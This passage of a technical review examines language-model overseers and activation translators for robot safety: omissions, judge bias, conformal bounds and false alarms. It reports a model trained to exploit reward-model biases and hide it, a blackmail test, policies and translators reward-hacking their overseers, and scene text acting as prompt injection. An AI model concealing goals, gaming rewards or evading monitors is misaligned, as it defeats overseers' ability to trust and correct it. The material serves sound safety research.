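The five tests apply to any policy, but the scores above come from language models and don't apply to other kinds of policy. Neither a chess engine nor a VLA's action expert can write, so engineers would need to connect separate language models to the policy and find text for the first stage of training. If they used captions of robot videos, the translator might just learn to caption the scene.

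An unrelated translator may also work much worse. When Li and colleagues had the language model Ministral read Llama's activations, accuracy on the currency questions fell from 79% to 0%, and on questions about athletes' sports from 84% to 20%. Adapters like those in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* may narrow this kind of gap.

The difference between themes and details is especially worrying for robots. "The robot is handing over a cup" is a theme, while "one finger is inside the cup" is a detail, and the guest's objection depends on the detail. Repetition may also be less informative for robots, because an arm that takes 20 commands a second produces ten activations in half a second. The scene hardly changes in that time, so a mistake about the finger could easily appear in all ten descriptions.

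One advantage of robots is that engineers can see what the policy does next. Denamganaï proposes changing a language model's state while leaving the conversation the same, so that a reader without the activations can only guess. On a robot, engineers could keep the camera image and instruction fixed and push the policy's activations towards closing the gripper. If the translation changed to "gripper closes next" and the gripper then closed, neither the scene nor general knowledge could explain the new translation. Ahmed and colleagues have done part of this with MIND. Pushing the activations along its named directions usually moved the arm in the way the names described. This is evidence that the names are accurate, but it doesn't test the sentences a language model builds from them.

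For a few critical claims, engineers could also check the translation against a probe. Dingeto trained a small language model so that chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations. An independent probe separated the verbaliser's true claims about those facts from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. With suitable training examples, a similar probe could check every mention of a finger in the water.

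## What happens to concepts the translator has no words for?

Checking a translation's claims can't reveal what the translation leaves out. If the cup is slipping and the translator produces only "gripper holds the cup, arm moves towards the person", every claim is true but the slipping is missing. A probe for slipping would expose the omission, but engineers would first have to think of looking for slipping.

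### Three causes of silence

Even if the policy's activations encode the slip, a report can omit it for any of three reasons.

- The interface destroys the information. The translator may read the wrong layer, or compress the activations so much that a steady cup and a slipping one look the same.
- The information reaches the language model, but training never taught the model to use it.
- No human word fits. The policy may group situations in a way that no ordinary phrase describes.

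Probes can help engineers find out why a robot's report omits a slip. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) probed vision-language models at the image encoder, the projection into the language model, and the language model's output. Engineers could do the same with a robot's translator. If a probe detects the slip in the policy's activations but not in the translator's tokens, the interface has probably lost the information. If a probe detects it in both and the report still omits it, the language model isn't using the information. A missing word is harder to diagnose, because a probe needs labelled examples and people can't label a concept they don't have.

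Adding tokens helps only when the interface loses information and the new tokens carry what was lost. It doesn't train the language model to report a slip or create a word for a concept that has none.

### A slipping cup

Suppose the policy's state consists of three numbers: the distance to the person, the arm's speed and the slip. The first two are measured from their averages, and the third is 0 for a steady cup and 5 for one that is slipping badly. The translator is a linear map that keeps only the first two:

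$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The language model receives the same two numbers either way, so it gives the same report, or the same probability of each report if it samples its words. A better language model wouldn't change this, and neither would a translator that spread the two numbers over 32 tokens. The reports could differ only if the map also read the third number.

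This is a case of a general result called the data-processing inequality. Let $c$ be the concept, $h$ the activations, $t$ the tokens and $z$ the report. If the system computes the tokens only from the activations, and the report only from the tokens, then

$$I(c; z) \le I(c; t) \le I(c; h),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In words, no processing step can add information about the slip. If slipping and steady cups are equally common and the slip is unrelated to distance and speed, the activations provide 1 bit about it and the tokens provide none. The inequality no longer limits the report in this way if the language model also receives a camera image, since it might notice the slip there.

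An anomaly detector that uses all three numbers does not have this problem. Suppose the numbers vary independently in successful runs, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance is then about 0.6 for the steady cup and 50 for the slipping one, and 50 is high enough to raise an alarm.

### How much does the interface lose?

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in three vision-language models. Each model uses a small network called a connector to project image features into the language model's input space. For each image, they listed the most similar images before and after this step and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. They also searched for bird photographs by similarity, and the last column of the table shows the recall among the first five results.

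| Model | Numbers per image, before and after | Similar images kept | Search score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 590,000 and 2,359,000 | 40% | 21.8 and 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 664,000 and 262,000 | 39% | 30.8 and 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,000 and 516,000 | 8% | 11.7 and 26.4 |

LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, yet searches get worse, so a large output doesn't guarantee that useful information stays accessible. Qwen's connector changes which images look similar more than the other connectors do, but it improves searches, so such a change is weak evidence of loss.

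In a second, more direct test, the researchers trained another network to rebuild the image encoder's output from the connector's output, one patch of the image at a time. LLaVA answered "18" when asked about the fifth number in one photograph, and several patches that contained the answer were among the hardest to rebuild. A better network might have recovered them, so this doesn't prove that the information was gone. But engineers could run the same test on a robot's translator to find the activations that its tokens convey badly.

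The translator can also miss a concept because of the layer it reads. Bazzani and Mossing trained a natural language autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then applied it to models that conceal a secret word. For six of the words, it worked better with activations from an early layer. A version that received 28 layers at once revealed those words more often. The chess system LLAMIA also reads only one layer of its engine.

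### Information that arrives but goes unmentioned

When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer, the right one is often present inside it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported an early example, using simple questions such as whether two circles overlap. Probes could answer these questions from the image features both before and after the projection, so the paper concluded that the language models had the information but failed to put it into words.

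Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this is in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the model's internal state contained evidence of the object and the right answer. They found this evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

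A probe can also find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers added noise to the objects and counted how often the probe then found nothing. If it finds nothing at least that often when evidence is truly missing, at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's involved unused evidence. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence, compared with 12% of the others. The models are small and the questions simple, but the results suggest that engineers shouldn't assume the interface caused an omission. Some omissions may also have a simple remedy. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that if correcting a bias in the model's outputs closes a gap, the gap isn't evidence of a deeper failure.

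Training can make a translator stop mentioning something. Early in training, Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders became better at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind an answer to a maths problem. They later became worse at both, although their reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have replaced details useful to an auditor. In the same way, a translator could learn to describe the room instead of mentioning a slip that barely changes a robot's activations.

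Sometimes the activations may lack the information, in which case no translator can supply it. After the first 100 steps of training, nothing the researchers tried made the same autoencoders better at revealing whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer.

### Concepts that grandmasters learned from examples

The best evidence that a policy can hold concepts outside people's ordinary vocabulary comes from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation method to find directions in AlphaZero's activations that might represent concepts. They first discarded candidates that another network could not learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then discarded those that were not new compared with human play, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer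 than 2 candidates in 100 remained.

Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. If the puzzles were split evenly over the three stages, the smallest gain is one more correct answer out of 16 and the largest is five more out of 12. With so few players and puzzles, practice or luck could account for part of the gain.

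The players learned from positions and moves, without a verbal definition. This suggests that a policy can use ideas that even leading experts haven't fully learned, and that people can pick up some of them from examples. It might still be possible to describe these ideas in words. The 97.6% figure isn't the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people can't express, because many of the rejected directions may not have been concepts. The problem is probably more serious for a policy that outperforms people than for an arm that hands over cups, because people already have a word for a cup slipping.

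### An audit that depended on coverage

A translator can also miss a concept that does have a name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden goal. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of the model's behavior, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

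Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) described similar auditing agents a year earlier in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents succeeded with a dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The dictionary apparently then had no clear feature for the concept the agents needed.

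For the new experiment, the researchers trained a dictionary and a natural language autoencoder on general text, using activations from just before the model's middle layer. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause even without access to the model's training data. The dictionary didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

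The autoencoder worked only at a suitable layer, however. When the researchers trained one two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who read only that layer would have learned about the odd habits but not what connected them. The researchers used the same depth for their general evaluations, so an auditor who chose it as a reasonable default would have missed the most important concept.

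Because this autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. A translator built from an unrelated language model can't inherit a robot policy's concepts this way, so which concepts it can describe depends more on its own training data.

### Is the list of concepts complete?

A system like MIND uses a fixed list of named concepts, and engineers can measure how much of the policy's behaviour the list accounts for. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a completeness score for this purpose:

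$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}.$$

Here $a_f$ is the accuracy of the full network, $a_c$ is the best accuracy achievable when its later layers receive only what the concepts can convey, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means the concepts are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

Suppose we want to predict whether an arm will brake or continue. A person is near half the time, and the arm brakes in 90% of those moments and never otherwise. Someone who knows only whether a person is near can predict 95% of the decisions correctly, so the score is $\eta = (0.95 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.9$. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a general formula for the accuracy in such yes-or-no cases. If the score is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling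 more concepts.

A list of concepts can score high and still omit a dangerous one. If the slip changes the arm's decision in only one moment out of 1,000, a list without it can predict 99.9% of the decisions and score 0.998. The score also covers only concepts that affect the policy's output. If the policy encodes a finger in the water but ignores it, leaving the finger off the list wouldn't lower the score, even though the guest would object to the finger.

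### Monitoring the unexplained remainder

A reconstructor, like the one in a natural language autoencoder, offers a way to look for concepts that nobody listed. Engineers can subtract the state rebuilt from the report, $R(z)$, from the actual state:

$$r = h - R(z).$$

In the slipping-cup example, the report conveys distance and speed. The reconstructor can at best fill in the third number with its average, which is close to 0. The remainder is then about $(0, 0, 0)$ for the steady cup and $(0, 0, 5)$ for the slipping one.

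Engineers should look for unusual remainders rather than rely on the average size of the remainder, which can stay small when the report misses a rare event. If the cup slips in one moment out of 1,000, the report in this example explains about 98% of the variance even though it omits every slip. Engineers could collect remainders from successful runs, fit a Mahalanobis distance to them and set a conformal threshold. An alarm would mean that the state contains something unusual that is missing from the report.

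Nobody seems to have tested this on a robot policy. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, it could ignore changes that the report explains. If the report mentions a new tablecloth and the reconstructor can predict how tablecloths affect the activations, the remainder stays small, and the language model can classify the tablecloth as harmless.

However, the autoencoders for Claude models leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained even on ordinary text, so a slip would have to stand out against that remainder. The remainder can also be small when the report is wrong, because a reconstructor can learn to decode false words, as in Dingeto's experiments. An unusual remainder is a reason to investigate, but a normal one doesn't show that the report is complete.

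### New words, or "unknown"

When the same unusual remainder keeps appearing, engineers can look through the recordings for what those moments have in common. If they find it, they can train the translator to use a word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They taught language models one new word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. Both words stand for things people already understand, so the experiments don't show that the approach works for an unfamiliar concept.

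Engineers can also use a pattern they can't name. A label such as "pattern 17" could come with recordings of past examples and a note that the robot dropped the cup in eight out of ten. The grandmasters learned from positions in a similar way. Without such a record, the label is useless. As Liu says of the symbols extracted from a video model, a symbol has no meaning until someone establishes which physical conditions produce it.

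A translator could also output yes, no or "unknown" for each important question, such as whether the cup is slipping, much like a formal monitor with three verdicts. The language model could then distinguish a steady cup from one whose state the translator can't read. But if the translator output "unknown" as often as the Activation Oracles that kept only recurring answers, a robot that stopped each time would hardly move. This option also covers only the questions that someone thought to include.

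### Why silence doesn't mean safety

Translators often omit information that the model under study encodes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve language models that conceal a secret word. The descriptions of their activations included the word at only 14% to 27% of positions. The activations may not encode the word everywhere, but an overseer that checked one random position would usually miss it.

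Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 in a test that tempts it to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers translated its activations at 50 random positions in each response, and the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own text did, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a long response. But even descriptions of positions right next to the written statement failed to mention it.

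Reading more of a run at once doesn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over many positions so that one description could cover a longer stretch. Averaging made a fabricated answer that filled most of the stretch easier to detect, but a secret word that appeared mainly at one point harder to detect. It could hide a brief slip in the same way.

There is also no agreed way to interpret what a report leaves out. Denamganaï points out that training never requires a description to rule anything out, and that an empty statement such as "the model is processing text" is always true. Likewise, "gripper holds the cup" can be true when the cup is about to fall. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes these tools reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

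A report that doesn't mention a problem is more reassuring if the translator usually mentions that problem when it exists. Suppose the cup slips in 10% of handovers, and the translator mentions 20% of slips and never reports one that didn't happen. A report that doesn't mention a slip then lowers the probability of one only from 10% to about 8%. If the translator mentioned 95% of slips, the same report would lower it to about 0.6%. Engineers can use recordings of real slips to measure how often the translator mentions them, but they can't measure this rate for a concept nobody has identified.

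## Can the overseer's judgment be swayed, and can its error be bounded?

Even when the report is complete and true, the language model can misjudge whether what it describes is acceptable, such as a gripper with one finger inside a guest's cup. *HazardArena* (2026) measured such errors by giving models a short text with a robot's instruction and its planned interaction. From text alone, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped 92% of unsafe tasks but also 25% of safe ones. When it also saw the scene, it stopped 83% of unsafe tasks and 14% of safe ones. Newer models may do better, but accuracy on one set of questions doesn't show how easily a verdict changes for reasons unrelated to safety.

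### The same run in different words

A robot's run should get the same verdict however the goal is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots, with about nine rewordings of each goal. Models scored each run from 1 to 5. In one example, the same video got opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The table shows the share of runs that got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

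| Model | Different words | Different sentence structure | Result described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B, trained to score robot runs | 3% | 10% | 11% |

A run counts as inconsistent if the verdicts from its nine or so wordings contradict each other even once. Individual rewordings reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict less often, 4% to 10% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but training on robot runs improved consistency.

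Some contradictions may come from the model's own randomness. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates this randomness from the effect of rewording by also repeating each question in identical words. Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same, and 79.2% of the time when it changed. Across the 25 models tested, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 16 percentage points for coherence ratings, but only 6 for judgments of whether a statement was true. A specific question, such as "Is a finger in the water?", would probably get steadier answers than a request to rate the handover's safety, although only the broader request can reveal a hazard that nobody listed.

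Asking the overseer the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes randomness but not the effect of wording. In a small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked each question 20 times in each of two equivalent wordings, and the majority answer differed between the wordings in 5 of 20 cases.

### Order, length and generosity

FOREWARN's language model chooses among six descriptions of plans, so their order could affect its choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts and 32% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Bias towards longer answers also fell as models improved, but didn't disappear. If the robot has time to wait, engineers can check for an order effect by asking the model again with the plans rearranged, and reject any choice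 that changes.

Models can also score runs too highly. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a run in which the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel at the end. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robots, gave the run full marks. But it also gave only 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot opened a drawer as instructed, so making the model stricter would not fix all its errors.

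### Words in the scene

Kitchens contain a lot of text, on labels, packaging and mugs. If a translator or camera passes this text on, the language model receives it in the same stream of tokens as its instructions. Language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A mug with the slogan "Fill me up" could therefore influence the model's verdict on whether to pour, although nobody meant it as an instruction.

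Ignoring all text would be unsafe too, because a label might warn that a surface is hot. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven vision-language models as planners and found that they did not reliably follow useful signs while ignoring misleading ones. The misleading signs included innocent ones unrelated to the task. People could also exploit this weakness deliberately, which is one reason David C recommends fixed limits on what such a system can do, enforced by something other than a language model.

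The other overseers can be misled too. A reflection can give a shield the wrong distance, a faulty sensor can give a formal monitor a false proposition, and failed runs in the calibration data can make an anomaly detector too tolerant. In each case, engineers can in principle check the wrong measurement or label against the truth. A language model can also go wrong by misjudging what accurate text means for the task.

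### When the policy and the overseer make the same mistake

VLAs contain vision-language models, and the overseer may be built from a similar one, so it may make the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose the policy mistakes a small vase for a drinking cup. A faithful report of its internal state would read "cup". An overseer that also receives a camera image could detect the mistake, unless it too mistakes the vase for a cup.

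Language models share many errors of this kind. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random errors. Overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model graded the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

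Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models give higher grades to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. These studies used text questions, and nobody seems to have measured how much a robot policy's mistakes overlap with its overseer's. Until someone does, using an overseer from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

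Adding more language models helps less than their number suggests. With $k$ models and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes the panel equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Many of the questions were ambiguous even to people, which may have raised the overlap, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different kind of task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence, with ten models worth about 3.5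 votes.

### What happens when approval becomes the goal

An overseer may work well on a finished policy but badly on one trained with the overseer's approval as a reward. This training makes approved outcomes more common, whether or not they deserve approval.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, demonstrated this with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of several. They trained its policy on scores from Robometer, the model that estimates progress from video. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened. The table shows how often the trained policies opened the right drawer and how often they opened the wrong one. The simulation figures are the starting rates plus the published changes.

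| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer with edited images | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

Two routine checks would have missed the problem. Success rose during training, and Robometer separated the starting policy's successes from its failures well (AUROC 0.85). But most of those failures were obvious. Its AUROC was only 0.54 when separating successes from failures involving the wrong drawer.

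The mathematics shows why both outcomes grow. If training also penalises large departures from the starting policy, the ideal result is

$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Suppose the starting policy opens the right drawer in 20% of runs, with a score of 0.8, and the wrong drawer in another 20%, with a score of 0.7. The other 60% fail in obvious ways and score 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shares become 37%, 30% and 33%. The wrong drawer becomes more common although it scores lower than the right one, because both replace failures that score much lower still.

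The researchers used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. In that arrangement, training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%, with no such rise in the other two. They also found a remedy, shown in the last row of the table, which edits the images so that objects not named in the instruction appear in their original positions. Moving the wrong drawer then earns no reward.

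The same reasoning applies to reports in words. If the overseer approves "gripper closes on the cup" whether or not a finger is in the water, training on that approval does not discourage putting a finger there. Rewarding the translator for approval could be worse, because the translator can get more reward by leaving out "one finger inside" even though the arm's behavior hasn't changed.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a related effect in a small language model that was learning to write code and was penalised whenever a monitor detected cheating. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. When the monitor was a language model, cheating answers came with more justifying text, and most training runs still ended in cheating. Probes on activations also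 became less reliable, so the problem isn't specific to language-model monitors. Simulated monitors with purely random errors worked at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, probably because random errors have no pattern for training to exploit.

Engineers can avoid most of this pressure by not training the policy or the translator on the overseer's verdicts. Some pressure may remain if they test many versions of a policy and keep the one that raises the fewest alarms.

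### Turning a verdict into a bound

Engineers can calibrate a language model's verdict like an anomaly score if they use the probability it gives to "unsafe" instead of the word alone. *VLAW* (2026) uses a similar method to judge success. Qwen3-VL-4B accepted too many failed runs when it answered only yes or no, so the researchers counted a run as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This sharply reduced false successes in 40 hand-labelled runs, but a threshold chosen this way does not guarantee a limit on the error rate.

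*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims to guarantee a limit on the rate of missed hazards. In the basic version of such a method, engineers collect known unsafe examples and sort them by the model's danger score. With 99 examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe case of the same kind then has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed, by the same ranking argument as for an anomaly detector.

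Calibrating on unsafe cases rather than successful runs limits misses instead of false alarms, so there is no limit on how many false alarms the model's errors can cause. A model that can't recognise danger would meet the 5% target for misses only by raising an alarm almost every time. *CS-WCP* (2026) warns that such a guarantee doesn't show that a language model is accurate or unbiased.

A language model can also decline to judge difficult cases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a model's confidence so that it agrees with people at a chosen rate when it gives a verdict. When the model declines, a robot would have to stop or ask someone. The guarantee is for agreement with human labels, so it doesn't protect against mistakes in those labels.

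What engineers calibrate matters as much as how they do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* calibrates a VLM that chooses between robot plans, but assumes that the descriptions of those plans are correct and complete. With a translator, this assumption could hide many misses. Suppose the translator conveys 90% of hazards and the language model flags 90% of those conveyed. The system then catches

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81,$$

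or 81% of all hazards. A perfect language model would raise this only to 90%, because it can't respond to a hazard that it never hears about, except by a lucky false alarm. To catch 99%, both parts would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Engineers should therefore calibrate the whole chain, using hazards identified from the scene rather than from the translator's reports.

### What ends the bound

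The 5% limit holds only if the scores of new cases come from the same process as the scores used for calibration. A new kitchen or a change to the language model can alter that process.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small models to produce sets of answers that contain the right one 90% of the time. They then changed only the numerical precision of a model's weights, which companies often reduce to save memory, and its temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers. On one demanding test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, they did so 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The drop was smaller for other combinations of model and test,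 and in some the sets became more cautious than necessary. Engineers can calibrate for every setting they expect to use and adopt the most cautious threshold, though this leaves more cases undecided.

A new prompt also changes the scores, though the average may not show it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) told a language model to put accuracy first when comparing answers. The average score barely moved, but the share of questions with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than when Yorke only repeated the test. Replacing the model is a larger change, and the new model may not be better. In 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions or sizes of a model, Yang and colleagues found only two reliable improvements. After any such change, engineers should recalibrate before relying on the old limit.

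Shifts in the scene affect probes and anomaly detectors too. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds altered scenes and instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a probe on a VLA's activations. This helps in practice but does not restore a formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

### How many trials would be enough?

Engineers can also test an overseer directly and count its misses, and the earlier bound on a policy's failure rate then applies to the overseer's miss rate $p$. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still plausible after $n$ independent hazardous trials without a miss is the one that gives such a result a 5% chance:

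$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the overseer misses none of 300 hazardous trials, its miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss.

Only trials in which a hazard occurs count. If the cup slips in one handover out of ten, 30,000 slips take 300,000 handovers, or nearly seven months of continuous work at one a minute. The trials must also be independent, so 20 verdicts on the same second of video do not count as 20 trials, nor do nine wordings of the same question count as nine. Simulation is faster, but the result applies to simulated hazards rather than real ones. If the prompt or the model later changes, the old trials do not directly support claims about the new system.

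### Proof, statistical bound or measured accuracy

The table compares the best guarantee that each overseer can offer.

| Overseer | Basis of the guarantee | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Proof | Every sequence of actions that the shield allows | Events outside the model, or a wrong state |
| Formal monitor | Proof | The verdict on every run | A wrong proposition |
| Anomaly detector | Statistical bound | False alarms in runs like those used for calibration | New conditions, or a change to the policy |
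| Language-model overseer, calibrated on hazards | Statistical bound | Missed hazards like those used for calibration | New conditions, or a change to the policy, translator, prompt or language model |
| Language-model overseer, uncalibrated | Measured accuracy | The cases tested | No guarantee beyond those cases |

Most current language-model overseers belong in the last row. For example, Agia proves a limit on false alarms only for Sentinel's consistency score, not for the VLM or the two combined.

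A proof can cover situations nobody has tested, while a statistical bound allows failures at a set rate and doesn't show where they will occur. This is a large advantage for shields when a hazard must almost never get through. But if a shield depends on a camera system, someone still has to show that the system rarely misjudges distance. Showing by testing alone that it makes dangerous misjudgments less than once in 10,000 times takes the same 30,000 trials. Those trials are much easier to run, though, because a tape measure can settle the distance, whereas people may disagree about whether a guest would mind.

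## Do explanations in words help people respond to alarms?

When an overseer raises an alarm that the robot can't resolve itself, a person has to decide whether the problem is real and what to do. An anomaly score doesn't help much with either decision, but an explanation in words might, even if a probe or an anomaly detector raised the alarm. Experiments show that correct explanations help people work out why a robot has failed and, for some kinds of failure, how to fix it. There is much less evidence about wrong explanations of robot failures, but studies of other AI systems suggest that people often believe wrong explanations.

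### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its runs. Its overseer detects 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the successful runs. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32.$$

In 1,000 runs, the person in charge would get 45 real alarms and 95 false ones. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 5 of the other 860 runs would fail.

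As with the probe VLA-TuG, a smaller share of alarms are real when failures are rarer. If the robot failed in 1% of runs, only 8% of the same overseer's alarms would be real. If it failed in 5% of runs, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% for 90% of the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration can't guarantee a rate that low with fewer than about 190 successful runs.

Ignoring alarms like these can be reasonable. Someone who stops the robot at every alarm makes 95 needless stops to prevent 45 failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about twice as bad as a needless stop ($95/45 \approx 2.1$). Spilling hot water near a child is that bad, but spilling a few coffee beans may not be. Engineers usually worry more about missed failures than about false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they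 therefore tend to set alarm thresholds very low in safety-related workplaces, and most of the alarms are false. Operators may then respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### What false alarms do to people

Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed failures should reduce only reliance.

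*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials.

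| Alarm | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The alarm prone to false alarms was worse than no alarm. Students who had it responded more slowly and were less accurate at telling failures from normal trials. They apparently checked the gauge before acting on an alarm, but they still accepted 35% of the false ones. They also did worse at the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no reason to distrust its silence. The false alarms had therefore reduced reliance on the alarm's silence as well as compliance with its warnings, whereas misses reduced only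 reliance.

Each group was small, and the gauge failed far more often than a useful robot would. But more than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were real, compared with 32% in the robot example.

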